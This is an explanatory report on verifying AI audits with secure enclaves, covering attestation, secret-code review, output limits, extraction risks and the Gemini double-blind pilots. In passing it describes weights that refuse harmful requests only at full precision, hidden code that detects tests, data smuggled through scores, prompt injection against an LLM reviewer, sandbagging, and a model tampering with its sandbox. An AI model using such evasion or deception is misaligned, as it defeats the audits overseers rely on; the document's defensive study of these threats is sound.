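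Compression often changes little. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with their 8-bit versions. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 78.2% to 77.8%. The smaller Llama 3 8B dropped more on a mathematics test, from 20.4% to 15.2%. But an auditor can't assume the effect is always small, because *ReQOR* (2026) describes attacks in which someone prepares the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests at full precision but fulfils them once compressed.

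The system prompt can matter just as much. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model. If that is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before, during and after the incident. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, so a monthly audit could easily have missed it.

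An audit can cover more of this by hashing a full description of the system. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) suggests that an attestation should cover the weights, the rules that steer or filter the output, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), the serving code and the time. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds the prompt template and puts the approved hashes in a public log before any evaluation starts.

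If the system prompt is secret, the developer should add a long random value before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. A hash that covers the system prompt as well as the weights will also change more often. If a developer edits its system prompt weekly, each edit would invalidate the match, so the audit agreement has to specify which changes require a new test.

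### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 design from the University of Cambridge, tries to connect an audit to the model that answers each user. It has three steps:

- **Prepare.** This step is optional. An enclave compresses the developer's model M into a smaller model M<sub>q</sub> and signs the hashes of both.
- **Audit.** The developer sends M<sub>q</sub> into a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends in test code and data that it has agreed with the regulator. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
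- **Inference.** Users talk to a model in another enclave, which confirms that it is the audited one.

The signed statements go into a public transparency log, which works as a registry of audited models. It contains hashes and scores, so outsiders can look up a result without seeing the weights or the questions. A user would check a service like this:

1. The service's enclave downloads the audit statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation.
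2. The provider sends in the encrypted weights. The enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the statements.
3. The user's software checks the attestation and the log, then sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave returns the answer with a new attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The user can keep this last attestation and show it to a regulator as evidence of what the audited model said.

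In the pseudocode for the audit step in *Attestable Audits*, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the paper's text says the signature covers the score. A real system would have to sign the score too, or someone could attach a better one to a valid signature. The paper also doesn't discuss a provider's system prompt, so the last version in the invented example might pass.

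The prepare step raises a different problem, because it lets a provider serve the full model M when only M<sub>q</sub> has been tested. The log would prove that M<sub>q</sub> came from M, but not that the two behave alike.

Still, signing the hashes before and after a change could help when an auditor tests a version without safety training. If the developer did the safety training in an enclave, the auditor could confirm that the public model came from the version it tested. The Cambridge team mentions fine-tuning as a possible extension, though doing this in an enclave would be a large undertaking for a frontier model.

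### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro enclave. Nitro did not support GPUs, so the model ran on four CPU cores. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test and a test of toxic replies. They compared it with the same model outside an enclave and with an uncompressed version on a GPU.

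| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity (maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. *Attestable Audits* gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the four-core run without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The enclave run costs about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

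Most of that comes from using a CPU. The enclave itself reduced the speed by about 10% and roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The Cambridge team expects a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. That estimate looks pessimistic, since Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on a confidential H100 and lost 2.9% of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, or 15.4% with one.

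The differences in accuracy reflect compression more than the enclave. The three CPU versions differ by no more than chance would explain with 500 questions. The uncompressed model did better on MMLU, partly because the compressed one often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Excluding those answers raises the enclave's accuracy to 57.4%. The toxicity results for the enclave and the GPU differ by one reply.

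### Proof after the audit ends

A single audit can't show what the developer serves next month, because an attestation describes one machine at one time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, and advises organisations to treat a changed model fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends time limits or live certificates that downgrade automatically after a material change.

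**Attested deployment** gives the strongest continuing evidence. Every public server would run in an enclave and prove that it has the audited weights, prompt and settings. Apple and WhatsApp already run attested AI services, and the developer Cohere began offering confidential inference to businesses in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A developer that serves its model on chips without a confidential mode would have to move it to other hardware. The official app would also need to check every connection automatically, because if only a few experts checked, the developer could send them to attested servers and everyone else to a different model.

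Repeated random checks would change less of the developer's system. The simplest check, querying the public service through an ordinary account and comparing its answers with those of the audited model, works badly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test did better on larger models, but lost its power when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version. A provider that recognises test questions can also send them to the audited model.

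Recomputing answers is more reliable. *DiFR* (2025) checks each token against a trusted run with the same weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed, and allows for small numerical differences between machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces outputs exactly on many NVIDIA systems, provided the operator records details such as how many requests the GPU processed together.

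Both methods need the weights, which the auditor doesn't have. An enclave could solve this too. The developer would keep an encrypted copy of the audited model and commit to a record of its public traffic. Every so often, the auditor would pick random entries from the record, and an enclave would recompute them and report only whether they matched. Since the auditor picks the entries after the developer has answered the requests, the developer can't give those requests special treatment.

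If the developer uses a different model for a fraction f of requests and each check is reliable, n random checks will catch at least one substitution with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If f is 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If f is 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks, so this method would probably miss a special version served to a handful of customers. The developer could also leave requests out of the record. Requiring the developer to give users a signed receipt with each answer, which they could look up in the record, would make such omissions risky.

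## Reviewing secret code and limiting what leaves the enclave

Both sides of an audit need to approve all the code that runs in the enclave, but some of that code may be secret. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, reveals the model's design and contains optimisations that competitors would like to copy. The auditor's test code may contain a marking scheme or a new way to get past a model's refusals. The enclave can hide a program as easily as it hides the weights, but then one side has to trust its secrets to a program it has never read.

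Someone other than the developer could review the auditor's code. In *Attestable Audits*, auditors share their code and data only with the regulator, so the regulator has to judge whether the material is acceptable. This suits a private contractor's tests, but it helps less when the regulator is also the auditor, because the developer would have to trust the organisation it wants protection from.

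### Hiding code behind an allow-list

Trask and colleagues start from the observation that secret programs consist of ordinary parts. Inference code is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications, additions and similar operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The secret lies in how the developer arranges them, and none of them needs to send data anywhere. A tool called syft-restrict uses this to let each side hide part of its code:

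1. The two sides agree on an allow-list of operations that can't send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere from which it would leave.
2. The developer uploads its code and marks the passages it wants to hide.
3. The tool checks that the hidden passages call only operations on the list.
4. The auditor receives the code with those passages blacked out, along with evidence that they passed the check.
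5. The auditor reads the rest and decides whether to approve it.

The auditor might see, for example, that a hidden passage of code takes a question and returns a probability for each possible next word, using only 12 named operations. The auditor would learn little about the model's design, but could follow the returned numbers through the visible code and confirm that they go only where they should.

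The auditor can hide its own code in the same way. The list of operations this code may use has to be stricter, because Trask and colleagues require that these operations also don't leak the developer's intellectual property. It is hard to tell whether an operation meets this requirement by looking at it alone. Addition is harmless when a program adds up marks, but it could also help to pack pieces of the weights into a score.

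### What the check could miss

Trask and colleagues say the method gives each side confidence in both the privacy and the "veracity" of the evaluation. The privacy claim is stronger, because an allow-list restricts where data can go but doesn't show that the evaluation is genuine. Any language model consists of permitted operations, so the hidden code could contain a second, safer model and switch to it whenever a question looked like a test, much as Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests. The enclave should at least sign a hash of the hidden code, so that in a later dispute an investigator could demand the code and confirm that it was the version that ran.

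Hidden code could also misuse an output that both sides have approved. Suppose the developer will receive a right-or-wrong mark for each of 1,000 questions. The developer's inference code processes the questions, so it could answer some correctly and others incorrectly in a pattern that encodes 125 bytes of their text. The code could also send a signal without any output by taking longer on some answers than others while the host monitors the machine's power use.

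The list is safe only if every operation on it is safe. NEAR AI's function for updating weights, for example, could run an attacker's code. Python lets a program replace one function with another as it runs, so a checker that looks only at function names could approve a call that does something else. Large models may depend on proprietary operations that no public library contains, which is why the Gemini pilot could not check all of Google's code this way.

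A sandbox would reduce some of these risks. The enclave would run the hidden program in a compartment that has no network or disk access, only one input and one output of fixed size. An unexpected function would have nowhere to send data, although the sandbox would not stop a dishonest calculation or a message hidden in the marks. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* instead requires a secret program to pass a check against the data owner's privacy policy, without exposing the program's code.

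### A language model as the reviewer

A human reviewer could judge what a program is for, which an allow-list or a sandbox cannot do, but would learn the secrets in the process. One proposal is to put an open-weight language model in the enclave and let it read the material that the two sides may not show each other. They agree in advance on the model, its instructions and the possible verdicts, and attestation confirms that the enclave is running what they agreed on.

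For example, the model might read the developer's hidden code and answer "Does this program treat some prompts differently from others?" An ordinary program then releases only a yes or a no from the enclave, so the verdict can reveal at most one bit per run, whatever the model does. The arrangement resembles the neutral organisation that Bucknall and colleagues considered, except that the model retains nothing after the enclave shuts down. A prototype already runs simple examples in a real enclave.

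The main weakness is that the model reviewing the code is open. Both sides need to be able to examine it, but this also lets the developer practise on an identical copy. In an attack called prompt injection, the developer could add a comment to its code, such as a claim that a reviewer has already approved a passage, and reword it until the copy reliably finds nothing wrong. Stripping out comments and renaming variables before the model reads the code would limit where the developer could put such messages.

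A closed model would be harder to practise against, but both sides would have to trust its supplier. The model could also leak one bit about what it had read by returning a false verdict. A majority vote among five models from different suppliers would make this harder because at least three would have to collude.

The language model will sometimes be wrong. A developer that it wrongly flags could submit more evidence, but the enclave should record every failed attempt, because appeals also give a dishonest developer more chances to find wording that changes the model's verdict. A language model seems more useful for finding suspicious passages than for certifying that there are none. The allow-list is a narrower check, but persuasive wording can't change its result, so an audit with secret code should probably use both.

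### The glass-box design

White-box tests require releasing more than a score from the enclave, or at least running more complicated calculations inside it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, looked for secure ways to let outside evaluators study a model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a "glass-box" that lets the auditor observe the model as it runs but not read its weights.

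Pour Demain, the think tank where Tlaie works, has designed an architecture of this kind. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it gives the auditor four instruments. The right-hand column below is an assessment of what each might reveal if its results left the enclave unchecked.

| Instrument | What the auditor can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Record the model's internal numbers, for example to look for signs of lying | The number and width of the layers, and some information about the weights |
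| Representation steering | Change those numbers as the model works, for example to suppress its awareness of a test | Answers that the public model would refuse to give |
| Expert-routing analysis | See which groups of parameters, called experts, the model uses for each word | The number of experts and how the model divides work among them |
| Input gradients | Measure which words in a question affected the answer most | Some information about the weights |

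Researchers have used gradients to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly, so gradients sound the most dangerous. However, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains that this line of attack doesn't scale to production language models.

The auditor's code would use these instruments through what the ICML paper calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. The code could, for instance, request the activations at layer 40 for a particular question, but no command would return a weight. The interface also makes the auditor's secret code easier to accept, because a sandbox can block the code's access to everything else.

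Results then pass through a "governed egress pipeline", which limits how much of the model an auditor could extract. In an audit, the checks before release might go like this:

1. The enclave accepts only the agreed format, such as a table of 20 numbers. It rejects encrypted or compressed files, because it can't tell what they contain.
2. It rounds every number. A percentage rounded to a whole number can carry less than 7 bits of information, whereas one at full computer precision could hide about 50.
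3. It adds the file's size to a running total for the whole audit and refuses to exceed the limit.
4. It runs each approved program only once. Otherwise the auditor could change a setting slightly, run the program again and learn a little more each time.
5. It encrypts the result for the agreed recipients.

Some of this software exists. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes a rule that lets a program run only once and another that restricts it to a named dataset. There are only a few such rules, and they work alongside manual code review. Pour Demain has also demonstrated its access controls with an interpretability tool, which ran more slowly in the enclave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still identifies a gap between possible and existing secure audit infrastructure.

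### How much fits within a size limit

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a limit on outgoing data also limits how much anyone can steal, whatever method they use. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Anthropic has said it may add such limits to servers that hold unencrypted weights.

Raw activations would use up such an allowance very quickly. For a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, at two bytes per number, the activations for 1,000 tokens take up

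1,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720,000 bytes,

or about 1.3 GB. With a limit of 100 MB, the auditor could take out the activations for only 76 tokens. The table shows how this compares with other results from a test of 1,000 questions, if each answer is 2,000 tokens long and each token takes 17 bits.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Within 100 MB? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Yes |
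| Total score out of 1,000 | 10 bits | Yes |
| A right-or-wrong mark for each question | 125 bytes | Yes |
| All the answers | About 4 MB | Yes |
| Activations from one layer for every answer | 33 GB | No |
| Activations from all 80 layers for every answer | 2.6 TB | No |

The last file would be more than three times the size of GLM-5's weights, so an auditor should analyse activations inside the enclave wherever possible. For example, if the auditor has trained a small program to recognise signs of lying, it can send in that program and take out one number per answer, or about 2 KB for the whole test.

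A 100 MB limit also protects the weights as a whole very well, since it is only about 0.013% of a 744 GB model. A thief could compress the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves willing to retrain a model afterwards could shrink it by a factor of 16 to 100. GLM-5, if stored at two bytes per parameter before compression, would then take up between 15 GB and 93 GB, so 100 MB would still be less than 1% of it.

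Smaller secrets, such as a system prompt, the hidden inference code or some adapters, could easily fit within 100 MB. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may consider even the size of the weights, a single number, to be sensitive.

### What small outputs reveal about the architecture

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 how to work out a model's width from its outputs. At each step, a language model's last layer multiplies a list of d numbers, x, by a fixed matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

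z = Wx.

The list of scores, z, might have 100,000 entries, but every such list is a combination of the same d columns of W, where d is the model's width. Anyone who collects more than d lists can therefore learn the width by counting how many are independent, since further lists are combinations of the earlier ones.

With this method, they found the widths of several OpenAI models. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most providers now show customers the probability of only the token the model chose.

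The restrictions did not stop the leak entirely. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, combined those single probabilities with measurements of how long the model took to start answering. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with more than three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%.

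That attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At the 2,500 tokens per second that MiniMax-M2.7 reached in confidential mode, this would take about two and a half years, so it is hardly a threat during a 200-hour audit. But an auditor with grey-box access may see the probability of every token, which makes the 2024 method possible again. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, that method would need only slightly more than 8,192 lists of scores.

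A size limit wouldn't keep the model's width secret, because the auditor's code could calculate it inside the enclave and export only the answer, "8192". With activation capture, the code could simply read the width from the length of the activation list. The developer therefore has to check what each exported number means as well as its size. If the developer can't hide the architecture without ruining the test, it could ask the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, or accept the leak.

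Even an ordinary test score can reveal roughly how large a model is. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. Li compared the scores of 93 open models with their known sizes and used the result to estimate the sizes of closed models, with a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction. These estimates would usually distinguish a model with 500 billion parameters from one with 10 trillion, but are too coarse to distinguish it from one with 700 billion.

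Anyone can put Li's questions to the public API of a model already on sale, so the same score from an audit reveals nothing new. The leak matters more for an unreleased model. The leak may also be larger for a version without safety training, because refusals lower a model's score and make the model look smaller than it is.

### Imitation from answers

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes recovering a model's weights or architecture from copying its behaviour by training another model on its answers. A 100 MB limit would allow about 23,500 uncompressed answers of 2,000 tokens each. Brown and colleagues note that copies made from answers alone usually perform much worse than the original, but a competitor might still find them useful.

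Developers normally look for such copying in their API traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query may look innocent, so the evidence emerges only over many queries. In an enclave, the developer can't see the queries. Limiting the number of full answers that may leave would protect the developer better than limiting the number of megabytes.

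Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a model can convey in ten bits. Anthropic's small Haiku model asked the larger Opus model ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, then tried the problem again. They report that this recovered 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, which makes even a tiny output look dangerous.

Haiku made most of that gain without Opus. On 110 school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku got 23.3% right when Opus answered its questions and 19.1% when it answered them itself. On the other tests, help from Opus changed the score by between −4 and +9 percentage points. Ten bits can therefore reveal a specific fact, such as a model's approximate size, but copying a model's abilities takes far more data.

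### Scores or transcripts

The developer would prefer to release only a total score, because that leaks the least information. But a total score can be nearly useless to the auditor when a result looks odd. For example, if the scoring program can't read some of the answers, the auditor could easily blame the model for what is partly a marking problem. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is just as ambiguous, because the model may have refused, tried and failed, or deliberately done badly.

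In the general design by Trask and colleagues, the evaluator receives only aggregate results. The Gemini pilot released more. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that one of the evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), decrypted and graded its run by itself. This let AVERI's staff read the answers, but required releasing them to AVERI.

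A sample of transcripts would often be a reasonable compromise. The enclave could mark all 1,000 answers, release the scores, and then pick 30 transcripts at random for the auditor to read. If the scoring program marks a proportion p of the answers wrongly, the chance that at least one of these errors appears in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>30</sup>.

A random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one error if the program gets one answer in ten wrong, but only a 26% chance if it gets one in a hundred wrong. The auditor should also be able to request a fixed number of further transcripts after seeing the scores, because a random sample may miss the one answer that needs explaining. Fifty transcripts would take up about 0.2 MB and would be of little use for imitating the model.

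In white-box work, each experiment often depends on the last result, so the two sides could agree on a total allowance and a set of permitted instruments, and let the auditor choose how to use them. The allowance should limit the number of experiments as well as the bytes released, because a program can fit a sensitive fact into a very small file.

The developer may want to see the transcripts if it disputes a bad result, but the answers would probably reveal the questions. Before shutting down, the enclave could encrypt all the transcripts and split the key between the developer and the auditor, so that neither could open them alone. If the dispute became serious, both could give their halves of the key to a judge or an agreed expert.

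## Enclave evaluations carried out so far

Only two enclave evaluations of a language model are publicly known to have used both a secret model and secret questions. Google DeepMind announced both in August 2026, and both tested the same small Gemini model on Google's own cloud. They followed a 2024 pilot that used a public model and public questions.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small open model, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA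 H100 GPU.

The evaluation went like this:

1. Each organisation set up its own small group of servers with PySyft, OpenMined's software for controlling outside access to private files. It loaded its real file and a mock version, which had the same structure but invented contents.
2. The organisations changed their firewall rules so that the servers and the enclave could connect.
3. A researcher used the mock files to write a test program in Python, and submitted it with rules on what it could use, when it could run and who would receive the output.
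4. Both organisations read and signed the program. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave's attestation.
5. The servers sent the real files to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues don't report GPT-2's score, which would mean little with only five rows of data. They focus instead on how long the process took. With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the other 96% or so agreeing on what to run.

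This program contained no secrets, so real code would presumably take much longer to review. The organisations also needed internal approval to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list the time this took as one measure of the pilot's success but do not report it.

The participants had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and some asked for a simple indicator like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website. This would save time, but someone would still have to examine what the indicator stands for.

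A designer who worked on OpenMined's platform had noticed similar difficulties in interviews and workshops with AI labs, NGOs and researchers between 2021 and 2023. According to *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, even when the enclave worked as intended, organisations struggled to interpret its security guarantees and were unsure how their rules would be enforced. The designer's prototypes included a page where each side could see a proposed program's purpose and vote on the program.

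The pilot also let the researcher see the model's full architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a company would hardly accept it for a commercial model. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

### The two Gemini evaluations

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Gemini evaluations on 27 August. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, using prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts.

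AVERI's evaluation ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100. The machine used Google's Confidential Space, and PySyft managed code submission and approval. Google's own server program ran the model. MLCommons had previously tested encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space.

The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, and a group of AI models normally grades the answers. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered hazards including cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech, violent crime, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The suppliers had written them under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working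 groups that developed the benchmark, so a leak would have harmed MLCommons.

Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave as it started up. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined says that Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

The Singapore institute used prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore. Trask and colleagues say little else about this evaluation, which is unfortunate because, of these evaluators, a government institute is the closest to a regulator.

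| | 2024 pilot | AVERI's evaluation | Singapore's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Reserved AILuminate prompts | The institute's own private prompts |
| Enclave | AMD processor and H100 on Azure | Intel processor and H100 on Google Cloud | GPU enclave on Google Cloud |
| Who received the output | The researcher who proposed the test | AVERI | Presumably the institute |
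| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU | Presumably the same |

Neither the technical report by Trask and colleagues nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give the scores, number of prompts or running time for either Gemini evaluation. Publishing a total score would have revealed almost nothing about the prompts. AVERI could also have learned something about contamination by running some of the public practice prompts as well, since a much better result on those might have meant the model had seen them in training.

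### Where the Gemini pilot departed from its design

Trask and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's shortcomings. The allow-list check could not cover all of Google's code, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source operations would have been too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI agreed to proceed with some code that it could neither read nor check against the list.

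Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation, although the design calls for each participant to verify it.

The 2024 pilot's code was more open to inspection. Both organisations could read all of it, but only because the model was public. No pilot has yet kept a commercial model secret while accounting for all the code that handles the auditor's questions.

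This matters even if everyone is honest, because unread code can also contain mistakes. Trask and colleagues do not describe an outside review of the complete Gemini system like the one Trail of Bits did for WhatsApp.

### Whether Google could have read the prompts

The claim that a host would need the chip maker's help to defeat an enclave is most reassuring when the host has little interest in its customers' data. In this pilot, Google was the host, the developer of the model under test, the builder of the operating system and the verifier of the attestation. It had at least four possible ways to get the prompts without Intel's help:

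| What Google could have done | Why it might have worked | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden a function in the Gemini server that copied the prompts out | The server handles decrypted prompts, and AVERI could not inspect all of its code | Allow-listing, together with a sandbox that has no network access |
| Built a doctored version of the operating system | Nobody outside Google could rebuild it and compare | Reproducible builds |
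| Signed a false attestation result | AVERI relied on Google's verdict | AVERI checking the chip's own report |
| Tapped the server's memory | Google had physical control, and researchers have stolen Intel attestation keys this way | A host with no stake in the result, or a jointly guarded machine |

Nothing suggests that Google did any of this. The server also received its prompts through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine, so it did not need a network connection to receive them. However, Trask and colleagues don't say whether anything would have stopped the server from opening one.

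The assumption about collusion therefore gave AVERI very little protection against deliberate action by Google. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but this is true only if Google did not subvert its own system.

The pilot gave much better protection against accidents, because the prompts bypassed Google's ordinary API and its logs. An employee who only had access to the host machine would also have found them hard to read. That was probably enough for this evaluation, since stealing the prompts would have required several people and risked a scandal, all to get a better score on an old model. A developer would have a stronger motive to steal them if an audit could delay the release of a new model.

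The enclave protected Google's weights from AVERI better than it protected AVERI's prompts from Google. AVERI received only the model's answers and had no control over the server, the operating system or the attestation service.

Azure hosted the 2024 pilot, so the developer, Anthropic, did not control the machine. If the Gemini pilot had also used another company's cloud, operating system and verification service, Google would have lost every option in the table except the hidden function. But Google would have had to send its weights to a competitor's data centre, which may be one reason it didn't do this.

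### What the pilots show about feasibility

The main achievement of the Gemini pilot was organisational. Google allowed its weights into an enclave with an outsider's test, and MLCommons allowed unused prompts onto Google's servers. OpenMined says Google's security, legal and engineering staff engaged seriously with the unfamiliar system. Trask and colleagues consider this kind of confidence essential, because the method is useful only if organisations will trust it with real secrets.

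The pilot also showed that a developer can run a commercial model on hardware suitable for an enclave even if it trained the model on different hardware. Google trained the model on its own TPUs, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, but ran it on an NVIDIA chip for the pilot.

Google was risking an older, low-cost model, though, rather than its most valuable one. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came out in June 2025, about 14 months before the announcement. By then Google had released at least two newer models in the same line, the latest of which is described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). OpenMined's term "frontier-class" therefore seems generous.

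The tested model was also fairly small. It ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, so its weights presumably took up less than a ninth of the space that GLM-5's need. Anyone who reads the technical report can infer this too, so publishing the machine type may have revealed something about the model's size.

### What nobody has tested yet

Other groups have tested some of the missing features on models that were already public. The *Attestable Audits* prototype tied audit results to a small Llama model, and McCann-Sayles and Verma describe white-box tests of GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs. Nobody appears to have published a white-box enclave test of a secret model or an enclave audit that runs across several machines.

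TikTok's general framework, ManaTEE, began in 2024 and is now an open-source project under the Confidential Computing Consortium. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes how the developer and its partner agree on a test script, which an enclave then runs on the developer's private model. The signed result includes hashes of the model and the script, so the partner can check which script produced the score. Both sides know the script, which avoids the problem of reviewing secret test code. This method would suit a public benchmark, but it would not be enough for a regulator that wanted to hide its questions.

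White-box work would make approval a bigger burden. If each experiment needed as much discussion as the 2024 test, 20 experiments would take about nine hours of joint meetings, unless the two sides had approved a set of tools in advance.

Using several machines would raise questions about how to schedule the work and divide the cost. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model.

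Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help test highly capable models for skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop immediately. The pilot did not test this. Ordinary attestation would not be enough, because the chip measures software only as it loads. Another program would have to watch for later changes and stop the test.

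All the developers in these pilots took part voluntarily. PySyft runs code only after both sides approve it, so an unwilling developer could delay an audit indefinitely by finding a new objection to every version of the auditor's program. A regulator with legal powers would need a deadline for objections and someone to settle disputes about the code. It would also need a stronger check that the developer had loaded the right model, since Trask and colleagues describe none.

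Fifteen of the 30 people who wrote the technical report list a Google affiliation, so it is not an independent assessment. A useful next pilot would use dummy prompts and let the developer's engineers try to secretly send them out through the hidden code. The auditor would not know which runs contained an attempt, and the pilot would measure how many attempts the auditor caught.

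## Apple Private Cloud Compute as a working example

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models on servers for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed it so that its own staff can't read those requests. An auditor who wants to keep test questions from the company that runs the model faces the same problem, although PCC itself does not audit anything. PCC serves hundreds of millions of people, according to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026), whereas the enclave audits so far have been small pilots.

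### Why Apple built it

Apple's servers needed the unencrypted text of each request. End-to-end encryption, which protects iMessage, would not have worked, because a model has to read a request to answer it. Computing directly on encrypted data did not scale to large language models, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024).

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system in 2024, describes what can go wrong with that text on an ordinary cloud service. Even if the company promises not to log requests, an engineer who is trying to fix a fault might record thousands of them by accident. Administrators usually have remote logins for emergencies, which criminals try to steal. Apple set five requirements for its own system:

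- **Stateless computation.** The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs.
- **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits protect the data, and the protection doesn't depend on outside components such as load balancers.
- **No privileged runtime access.** Staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't go after one chosen person's data without a broad attack that someone would probably notice.
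- **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the same software handles real requests.

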